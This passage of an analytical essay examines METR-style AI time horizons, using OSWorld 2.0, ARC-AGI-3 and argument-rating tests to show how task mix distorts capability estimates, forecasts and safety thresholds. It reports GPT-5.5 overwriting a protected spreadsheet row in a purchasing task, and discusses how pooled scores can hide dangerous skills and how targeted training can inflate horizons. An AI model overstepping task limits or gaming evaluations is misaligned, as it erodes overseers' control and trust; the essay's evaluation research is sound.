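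Longer workflows in the test were still harder for the models. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the workflows that take people less than 45 minutes. No model shown completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer. So how long a task takes people roughly predicts how hard it is for the models, even though a time horizon measured on software tasks greatly overstates their chance of success here.

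The researchers also looked for individual workflows that are easy for people and hard for agents. They called a workflow easy for people if it takes them less than 30 minutes, hard if it takes more than 2 hours, and medium if it falls in between. A workflow counted as hard for agents if five models' average partial score on it was below 30%, and easy if the average was above 70%. Of the workflows that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of the medium workflows and 44.4% of the easy ones. Only 11.1% of the workflows that were easy for people were also easy for agents.

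*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that the trends found in software carry over only partly, because what a task demands matters as well as how long it takes. However, the human-easy group provides little evidence for this. If the comparison includes all 108 workflows, the percentages fit only one split, with 9 easy, 61 medium and 38 hard. Only four short workflows were then hard for agents, and the difference between 44.4% and 57.4% could easily be chance. The average also includes models much weaker than the best, which makes it difficult for any workflow to count as easy for agents. The low success rate across the whole test is stronger evidence of a mismatch than these four cases.

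### How the agents failed

The agents could usually click the right buttons and write working code. They scored lowest when they had to work out something missing from the instructions, keep track of many items, choose between conflicting sources, or adapt to changes. In a purchasing task, a chat message overrode an earlier rule while the agent was reading another request, and a later correction changed the budget and the list of vendors. Agents often kept using the old information.

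Agents also guessed when they should have asked the user for information. In an application for a visa document, weaker agents submitted an incomplete form instead of requesting the missing evidence of funds. Agents rarely went back to their mistakes, and every model spent less than 7% of its activity recovering from errors and repairing them.

One failure fits Moravec's account well. A pop-up on a travel site kept moving, and its close button had moved by the time the agent clicked. A person would close the pop-up without thinking. But the agents saw only occasional screenshots, and the researchers added a three-second pause after every action, so part of the difficulty came from how they connected the agents to the screen.

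The purchasing task fits Moravec's account less well, because people did not evolve to track changes to a purchase order. The task is closer to what Kwa and colleagues call messiness, which includes situations that change while the agent works. People can also find such tasks tedious and make mistakes on them. The benchmark's creators had people complete every workflow to check that it was possible, but a fair comparison would also require measuring how often people new to a workflow get every detail right.

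The two leading models had different weaknesses. GPT-5.5 did most of its work through code and direct changes to files, and in the purchasing task it overwrote a protected row of the spreadsheet. Opus 4.7 used the visible programs more and left that row alone, but missed one person's approval of a purchase. GPT-5.5 had a higher average partial score on workflows that required visual precision (51.2% against 43.9%), while Opus 4.7 had a higher one on workflows where the agent had to know when to ask the user (52.0% against 43.1%, but on only six workflows).

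### Later scores on the same test

Scores rose quickly over the following months, but companies ran the test in different ways. The table combines figures from *OSWorld 2.0*, OpenAI and a leaderboard kept by Steel.dev.

| Agent | Completed in full | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Original version |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | About $16 per workflow |
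| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | Only workflows that need no internet access |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Modified tasks and grading |

The partial scores make agents look much closer to finishing this kind of work than they are. Fable 5.1 earned more than three-quarters of the credit but left most workflows incomplete. If the modified tasks were about as hard as the original ones, the completion rates correspond to horizons of roughly an hour for Fable 5.1 and 20 minutes for Opus 4.8, which would be rapid progress from a low starting point.

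OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at asking questions when the answer matters and at handling new requirements during a task, two of the weaknesses that *OSWorld 2.0* found. OpenAI supports the first claim with examples, so it is hard to tell how much of the score improvement came from better judgment about when to ask.

AI agents also leave much of the work undone on other tests of long professional tasks. Snorkel AI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has the top score on Agents' Last Exam V1.1, at 47.5%. The tasks in that test combine code, files, web access and desktop software.

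### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designs tests that people can pass without training but AI systems cannot. Its latest, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of turn-based games that require no language or specialist knowledge. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by experimenting.

When the test came out in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%.

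People attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or one every 10 minutes. For a task of that length, the usual formula gives an agent with a 12-hour horizon a 98% chance of success. The comparison isn't exact, because the ARC score also falls when a model needs more moves than people do. Even so, this was one of the largest recorded mismatches between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI.

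The gap between people and AI on ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% in September. In a separate run at the highest reasoning effort, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to keep learning more efficiently than AI even after models could finish the games.

The result also depended heavily on the software around the model. Under the foundation's standard conditions, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. With an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, the same model scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort. At low effort, the adapter raised its score from 17.5% to 98.0%. A game's difficulty for AI therefore depends partly on how well the model's memory works in a particular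 setup.

The games were not especially easy for people either. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. It removed or revised games that proved too difficult.

Across the 25 public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. Dividing the human time of 10 minutes by the 42% success rate, as METR did for OSWorld, raises it to about 24 minutes. The formula still gives an agent with a 12-hour horizon a 95% chance of success, so human failures explain very little of the original mismatch.

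The games show how quickly a mismatch between human and AI difficulty can change. Between March and September, the human time for each game stayed the same, but its difficulty for the best AI model changed almost completely. An evaluator who had adjusted a forecast to fit the March results would have been far too pessimistic six months later.

### Physical and social work

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning by experiment, but it doesn't require handling physical objects. METR estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet has a time horizon of two minutes for making coffee, which supports Moravec's claim, though the estimate covers only one chore and one model. METR's 2025 comparison of fields could not test whether chores that take people longer are also harder for robots.

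Researchers could settle the question by timing people on a varied set of chores and running the same robot many times on each. The set would need to include short chores that require delicate movements and long ones made of simple movements. If the robot failed at the short chores and completed the long ones, the time people take would be a poor measure of how hard physical work is for robots.

Evidence from *OSWorld 2.0* on dealing with people is also limited. The user in its workflows is another AI model that answers questions from a fixed set of facts. This tests whether an agent asks questions when it should, but the simulated user has no interests of its own to defend, so the test shows little about how agents would handle a negotiation, an angry customer or a team whose members disagree.

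A test of negotiation would need a human baseline in which people faced the same counterparts, with the same information and goals. The time people take might be an especially misleading measure of difficulty here, because a skilled negotiator can sometimes settle a dispute in five minutes by relying on trust that took years to earn.

### Judgment without quick feedback

The way companies train AI models suggests a different explanation from Moravec's evolutionary one. Models have improved greatly at coding and mathematics because a computer can check their answers and reward the correct ones. Newsroom America notes that this kind of training is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

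ARC-AGI-3 helps distinguish the two explanations. Exploring an unfamiliar environment is an ancient skill, so Moravec's account suggests that it should stay hard for AI. But models caught up within months, which fits the training explanation, because a computer can easily tell whether a player has won a game. Judging a philosophical argument is a recent skill by evolutionary standards, but no computer can check the answer. If the training explanation is right, models should have more trouble catching up on that task.

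METR included such tasks in its November 2026 update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful, although the best models had improved. The staff rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

Designing a useful evaluation is difficult for people too, so this result alone doesn't show that the task is easy for people and hard for AI. To test that, people would need to design evaluations in a known amount of time, and staff would need to score a mix of their designs and the models' without knowing which were which. Faisal reports that METR had only a few judgment tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

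METR's other example was scoring philosophical arguments, where models did worse than people, as the explanation based on training would suggest. METR (2026) had already included a test of this kind, *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation*, in its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) explain in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* how to test models on questions with no agreed answer. They ask how good a particular objection to an argument is, which experts can agree on much more easily than whether a moral theory is true.

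One of their examples is an argument with two premises:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.

It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument therefore seems to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises.

One objection is that the first premise already contains a moral claim. Three experts rated the strength of this objection between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and one can accept it without accepting any moral claim. A better objection is that the second premise introduces the moral claim, since if all her beliefs are true, so are her beliefs about what people ought to do. The experts rated that objection between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, mistakenly rated the first objection at 0.9.

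An expert needs about 5 to 15 minutes on average to rate a short argument and objection. For a 15-minute task, the usual formula gives an agent with a 12-hour horizon a 97% chance of success. If a model with that horizon regularly got such ratings wrong, its results would clearly not match the prediction. Cooper and colleagues found that letting models reason at length didn't typically improve their ratings, although it has helped greatly in mathematics.

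Such a test is limited because its answer key consists of human ratings. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 objections in the dataset, and most had no more than one other rating. A model with better judgment than the raters would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. However, the raters discussed their large disagreements, and Cooper rechecked the ratings where she differed most from the strongest AI judges, which should have caught some of the human errors.

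### Did evaluators choose these tests because AI fails them?

A sceptic could argue that these mismatches come from how researchers build tests. ARC Prize says that its tests aim at the "residual gap" between current AI and human learning, and that it designs harder tests as models improve. Cooper and colleagues added some objections to their dataset because the best AI judges disagreed about them. *OSWorld 2.0* targets kinds of difficulty that earlier tests neglected.

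Selecting tasks because an AI failed them can create an apparent mismatch between human and AI difficulty by chance. Suppose an evaluator runs a model once on 1,000 tasks, each of which it has a 50% chance of solving, and keeps the 500 or so that it failed. The model would seem unable to solve any of these tasks, but it would solve about half of them on a second attempt. A later model that was no better would also solve about half, which would look like a large improvement.

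This can't explain the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 or *OSWorld 2.0*, because those scores come from new runs on the finished tests. But the scores don't show how common such failures are in ordinary work. For example, only six of the workflows in *OSWorld 2.0* have a screen that keeps changing, and only ten involve new information that arrives midway. A typical office job could include far more or far less of either.

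The choice of benchmark tasks also favours AI. Understanding AI points out that most benchmarks, including METR's, use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Researchers choose such tasks for practical reasons, but agents are especially good at them. Leaving out most work that is hard to grade makes the time a task takes people look like a better predictor of AI success than it would be across a whole job. Concentrating on AI's failures has the opposite effect.

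Evaluators could avoid both problems by choosing tasks before any model attempts them. They could ask a random sample of workers to record what they do in a week, draw tasks at random from those records, and keep every task that people can do, even if it is awkward to grade. The tasks that GPT-4 screened out of Mertens and colleagues' job survey would be a good place to look for mismatches.

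## What the mismatches do to capability estimates

The results on searches, games and office workflows suggest that mismatches depend heavily on the kind of task, so a larger task suite won't average them out. A hypothetical agent illustrates what happens when an evaluator puts two kinds of task on one scale of human completion time.

### One agent with two horizons

The agent attempts search tasks and interactive tasks, such as filling in forms on a screen that keeps changing. On both kinds, its log-odds of success fall by 1 whenever the task takes a human twice as long. Its horizon is 16 hours on search tasks and 15 minutes on interactive ones.

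The table shows its chance of success on each kind and its average in a suite with equal numbers of both. The last column gives the predictions of a single curve with a slope of 1 that crosses 50% at 2 hours.

| Human time of the task | Search | Interactive | Equal mix | Single curve, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99.8% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 99% | 27% | 63% | 88% |
| 2 hours | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
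| 8 hours | 73% | 1% | 37% | 12% |
| 32 hours | 27% | 0.1% | 13% | 2% |

In the equal mix, the pooled horizon is 2 hours. But the agent solves 95% of the 2-hour search tasks and only 5% of the 2-hour interactive ones, so its chance of success isn't near 50% on any task of that length.

If we change only the mix of tasks, the same agent's pooled horizon goes from about 21 minutes when 20% of the tasks are searches to about 11 hours when 80% are. That is a 32-fold difference, or five doublings, which would take real models a year and a half at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months.

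The single curve also overestimates the 80% horizon for the equal mix. The agent's average success rate is 80% on tasks of about 11 minutes, but the curve puts the 80% horizon at 46 minutes, about four times too long. This error occurs even though the curve's slope is correct for both kinds of task and its 50% horizon is correct for the mix.

### Why pooling flattens the curve

On tasks that take humans between 15 minutes and 16 hours, the agent solves most of the search tasks and fails most of the interactive ones, so making a task longer within that range changes few results. At 2 hours, the log-odds of the average success rate fall by 0.18 per doubling of human time, which is below METR's minimum of 0.25. Human time is still a strong predictor within each kind of task.

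The slope of a fitted curve also depends on the easier and harder tasks at either end. If the suite's tasks are spread evenly over the doublings from about 2 minutes to 128 hours, the best-fitting logistic curve has a slope of 0.46. A standard approximation gives nearly the same answer:

pooled slope ≈ slope within each kind / √(1 + 0.39 × V)

Here V is the variance in log-odds among tasks of the same length. In the example, every task is 3 units above or below the middle, so V is 9 and the pooled slope is about 0.47. Nguyen and Fithian do the same kind of averaging numerically in their fuller model, where difficulty at each length follows a bell curve instead of taking two values.

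The fitted curve gives an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, much closer to the correct 11. So the large error comes from using a slope measured on more uniform tasks, which an evaluator may have to do when a benchmark publishes only an overall score.

Letting the slope vary causes a different problem. METR notes that a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the fitted curve has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom separately. The model's successes on long tasks make the whole curve shallower, even if it does as well as before on short ones.

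Pooling can also make the curve too steep, or reverse it, if the mix of tasks changes with length. Suppose all the suite's 15-minute tasks are interactive and all its 8-hour tasks are searches. The agent's success rate then rises from 50% to 73% as tasks get longer. If instead the short tasks are searches and the long ones are interactive, it falls from 99.8% to 1%, an apparent slope of about 2.2. METR's suite has some of this problem, because its shortest tasks are single decisions and many of its longest are research projects.

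### A few tasks at the decisive lengths

In late 2025, *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the leading models' horizons had been between 1 and 4 hours that year, and that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Six of those took people 2 to 4 hours, and most of the six were cybersecurity contests, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between 1 and 2 hours and none of those between 2 and 4 hours, and its horizon was 59 minutes. The post's explanation, which is a guess, is that Anthropic had held back on cybersecurity training because the skill is dangerous. If that is right, a choice about one skill lowered a number that people read as the model's general ability.

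A developer could also raise its model's horizon by training on the skills the tasks test. METR's documentation describes the topic of every task, so a company could buy or generate practice material on cybersecurity and machine learning. The post doesn't accuse anyone of doing this to raise their horizon. Companies have commercial reasons to train these skills, and OpenAI has said it targets them in its coding models.

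In the invented example, suppose a developer trains the agent only on searches until its search horizon rises from 16 to 64 hours. The pooled horizon in the equal mix doubles from 2 to 4 hours, even though the agent's results on interactive tasks haven't changed and its 80% horizon is still 11 minutes.

The post also shows that one can recover METR's trend from each model's overall score, without knowing which tasks it solved. The range of METR's tasks, nearly 17 doublings of human time, helps explain why. If the tasks were spread evenly over that range, each doubling of the horizon would add about 6 percentage points to the score. A commenter on the post gives scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about three times o3's and twice GPT-5's. The nine-point gap between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 should correspond to 1.5 doublings, or a factor of 2.8,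 which is close to the actual ratio.

The post concludes that the steady trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves produce the same trend, and showed this with a crude straight-line fit. The employee thinks the trend appears because the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and the models' raw scores have risen at a roughly constant rate. Nguyen and Fithian add that the fitting does not use release dates. If scores had stopped rising, horizons would have too, so the trend does contain information about the models.

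But converting a score into minutes gives every kind of success the same credit. A model that learned to solve the six tasks between 2 and 4 hours long would gain 3.5 points, which would lengthen its horizon by about half under the rule of 6 points per doubling. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), so learning to solve those six tasks could look like about 80 days of general progress.

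### Unrepresentative tasks and people

No model in METR's original paper solved more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result, because the messier tasks are closer to real work. METR's suite is a real example of one that mixes two kinds of task, tidy and messy, and METR's headline horizon depends on their proportions.

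Witkin also objects to how METR timed people. Many of the participants came from the professional networks of METR's staff, and METR had only about three successful attempts per task. METR paid participants $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest. Since only one person could win the speed bonus on each task, most could earn more by working slowly. Witkin concludes from this, and from the contractors' lack of context, that the human times are too long and the horizons therefore inflated.

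Witkin is also concerned that models may have seen the answers. Witkin identified 35 of the task families in METR's original suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. Seeing this material could have helped models on some tasks and not on others. METR later found some reassurance when it removed the public tasks from its newer suite, which had little effect on most models' 50% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main exception.

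### The level and the trend

The best reply to these criticisms is that the mismatches affect the level of the horizons but not their growth. If every human time is three times too long, every horizon is too. On a logarithmic chart, all the points move up by the same distance, so the slope of the trend line doesn't change. The doubling time is still correct, and a forecast made from it is wrong by a fixed number of months.

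This works in the invented example even though the two kinds of task are different. If the agent's horizon doubles on both kinds, the pooled horizon also doubles, whatever the mix of tasks.

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis is the most direct test of this reply. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic timing error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

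A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an error of that size changes the date at which agents reach any given horizon by a little over four months. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, the same error would have changed the date by more than eight months, so errors in the level matter less for forecasts when progress is fast.

The reanalysis also answers Witkin's prediction that confidence intervals for the human times would be enormous. METR calculates the horizons' confidence intervals by resampling tasks, families of tasks and models' attempts while keeping the human times fixed. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' intervals by only 14%, presumably because random errors on many tasks largely cancel out. If METR timed the wrong sort of people, the resulting errors wouldn't cancel out, and resampling from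 the same people couldn't reveal them.

Other evidence suggests the trend is fairly robust. An earlier version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports that when the shortest tasks are excluded, the growth rate between 2023 and 2025 was within 11% of the overall rate since 2019. Models also improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks, as we would expect if the gap between the two were constant.

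### When the trend is wrong too

The reply fails if the error changes with task length. Witkin expects experts to save little time on very short tasks and a great deal on long ones. Suppose experts need the full 5 minutes for a task recorded as 5 minutes, but only 1.6 hours for one recorded as 16 hours. The recorded times span 7.6 doublings and the experts' times only 4.3, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 6.4 months, which is still exponential progress but much slower.

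METR's estimated doubling time would instead be too long if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. METR's results on SWE-bench Verified also suggest faster growth, but they are based on times for people who know the code, and those times may be too low for the easier problems.

The reply also fails if agents improve at different rates on different kinds of task, as they seem to across METR's nine benchmarks. For example, the invented agent's horizon might double every 4 months on searches and every 12 months on interactive tasks.

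| Share of search tasks | Pooled horizon now | One year later | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 hours | 90 hours | 4 months |
| 50% | 2 hours | 8 hours | 6 months |
| 20% | 21 minutes | 43 minutes | 12 months |

The mix of tasks now affects the doubling time as much as it affects the level of the horizon. When one kind of task makes up most of the suite and the horizons for the two kinds are far apart, the pooled trend is almost exactly the trend for that kind. The 80% horizon can follow a different kind of task from the 50% horizon. In the equal mix, the 80% horizon depends almost entirely on the interactive tasks, so it doubles once a year, half as fast as the 50% horizon.

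When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the measured doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, and METR described the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition". ErnestScribbler's reanalysis uses METR's tasks, so it can't detect this sensitivity. Its 10% figure is a limit on how much certain timing errors could change the trend on those tasks, and the trend on other work could be quite different.

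Some defenders of the trend point out that METR found exponential growth on benchmarks in other fields. In the comments at Transformer, which ran the essay, Witkin replies that those benchmarks share METR's weaknesses. Many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. If the same bias affects every benchmark, their agreement is weak evidence that the trend holds elsewhere.

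A comparison with work inside AI companies suggests that the offset may be growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared them with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extensions of METR's trend predicted.

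A factor of 33 is about five doublings. Messier work inside the companies could explain much of it. So could the extrapolation from index scores, since neither side of the comparison used METR's tasks. The invented agent shows how pooling might contribute. After the extra search training, a single curve with a slope of 1 would put its 80% horizon at 92 minutes, up from 46. Its actual 80% horizon would still be 11 minutes, so the overestimate would grow from a factor of about 4 to about 8.

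Even on the same tasks, the growth rate depends on the definition of a horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. By that definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. People's success rates also fall as tasks get longer, so the human and model success curves cross at a shallow angle, and a small improvement in the model moves the crossing point a long way. If the model's slope is 0.6, a human slope of 0.43 would be enough to produce the difference in doubling times.

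### What this means for forecasts

A forecaster who extends METR's trend needs a starting level and a doubling time. The leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, a working week. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, time horizons would reach that length in about 20 months. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, reaching it would take more than three years. *METR Time Horizons* puts the original rate at about 3.3-fold growth per year, while the current rate is about tenfold. The choice of rate changes the date by about 19 months, far more than a 2.3-fold error in the starting level would.

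Past data may not be enough to choose the right curve for forecasting. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth models to METR's results. All four fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

A pooled trend is also a poor forecast for any particular kind of work. In the equal mix above, the pooled horizon reaches 8 hours after one year. The agent's horizon on search tasks is already 16 hours, while its horizon on interactive tasks will take five years to reach 8 hours, because it must double five times from 15 minutes. An employer relying on the pooled trend might expect the agent to do a day's work about half the time after one year, but if the job requires both kinds of task, the interactive part will hold the agent back for much longer.

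Training aimed at testable skills makes this more likely. According to Newsroom America, the central question about METR's November update is how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure. If it carries over completely, the pooled trend is a fair guide to both kinds of work. If only partly, the gap between them will widen as companies spend more on training with automatic checks, and forecasts for the harder-to-measure work will become too optimistic.

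### What this means for safety thresholds

A safety threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger precautions. Averages are especially risky here, because an agent may need only one dangerous skill to cause serious harm. Suppose the invented agent's strong skill is breaking into computer systems rather than searching, and its developer has promised extra safeguards once the agent's horizon reaches 8 hours. A developer relying on the pooled horizon of 2 hours would think it had plenty of time, although the agent's horizon on the dangerous skill passed 8 hours one doubling ago.

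Adding harmless tasks on which the agent is weak would lower the pooled horizon further. A developer could do this without meaning to mislead, by making the suite more representative of office work. Employers want a representative mix, but it is the wrong mix for deciding whether an agent is dangerous.

Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did much better on some research-engineering tasks than its time horizon predicts. Its 12-hour horizon and METR's average slope imply a 59% chance of success on an 8-hour task, but METR reports that it succeeded in at least 86% of its runs on each of four 8-hour research-engineering tasks. That result matters more than the pooled horizon to anyone worried about AI systems speeding up AI research, although four tasks of one type cover only a small part of a researcher's work.

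The 50% success level may also be the wrong one to use, because an attacker can often run an agent many times and needs only one success. With a 10% chance per attempt, 22 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. The invented agent's 10% horizon on its strong skill is about 73 hours, but the single curve, with its 50% horizon of 2 hours, would put it at 9 hours. Real attempts are less independent, and some attacks fail for good once a defender notices them, but an evaluator who looks only at a pooled 50% horizon could still miss most of the danger.

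Each dangerous skill should therefore have its own threshold, and the developer should act when the agent crosses any one of them. But if an evaluator tests ten skills and uses the highest result, the agent will sometimes cross a threshold by luck alone. The evaluator can retest that skill on new tasks before drawing a firm conclusion, and keep the precautions in place in the meantime.

### Better ways to report the results

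The most useful change would be to report a horizon for each kind of task, though dividing a suite might leave too few tasks for precise estimates. One of the METR paper's researchers says in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that they made only as many tasks as they needed for acceptable error bars, after spending more than $150,000 on timing people. Using only 32 of the 170 tasks would make the error bars about 2.3 times as wide (√(170/32)).

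This calculation assumes that the smaller set has the same slope. If tasks of one kind have a steeper curve, each result gives more information about where the curve crosses 50%. With evenly spread lengths and one run per task, the standard error of a horizon, in doublings, is roughly:

1 / √(slope × number of tasks per doubling)

Suppose the invented suite has ten tasks per doubling. The pooled curve has a slope of 0.46 and a standard error of 0.47 doublings. Each kind has only five tasks per doubling but a slope of 1, so its standard error is 0.45, and splitting the suite by kind loses no precision here. Splitting it by something irrelevant, such as the first letter of each task's name, would have left the slope at 0.46 and raised the standard error to 0.66.

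Evaluators should choose the kinds of task before they see the results. Otherwise they could keep dividing the suite until some group of tasks gave an impressively high or reassuringly low result. Each kind also needs both short and long tasks, so that the effect of length can be separated from the effect of the kind of work.

Evaluators should also state the task mix when they publish a horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's formal definition ties each horizon to an agent and a particular distribution of tasks. If evaluators publish the curve for each kind of task, readers can calculate the average for their own work. For example, an office where 90% of the 1-hour tasks are interactive could expect the invented agent to succeed on about 21% of them (0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 12%). The equal-mix curve would give 55%.

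Some variation will remain within any set of categories, so evaluators should report the spread as well. They can do this simply by giving the shares of tasks near the horizon that the agent solves every time, sometimes and never. At 2 hours, the invented agent would solve nearly half the tasks every time and fail nearly half every time. An employer who saw this would know to find out what separates the two groups before relying on the 50% figure. Nguyen and Fithian's diagnostic plots show the spread at every length.

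When human time doesn't predict success well, Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the agents' abilities from the Rasch model instead of converting them into minutes. This avoids claiming that an agent can do tasks of a certain length. The abilities still depend on the mix of tasks, since an agent that is strong on searches will score higher on a suite with more of them.
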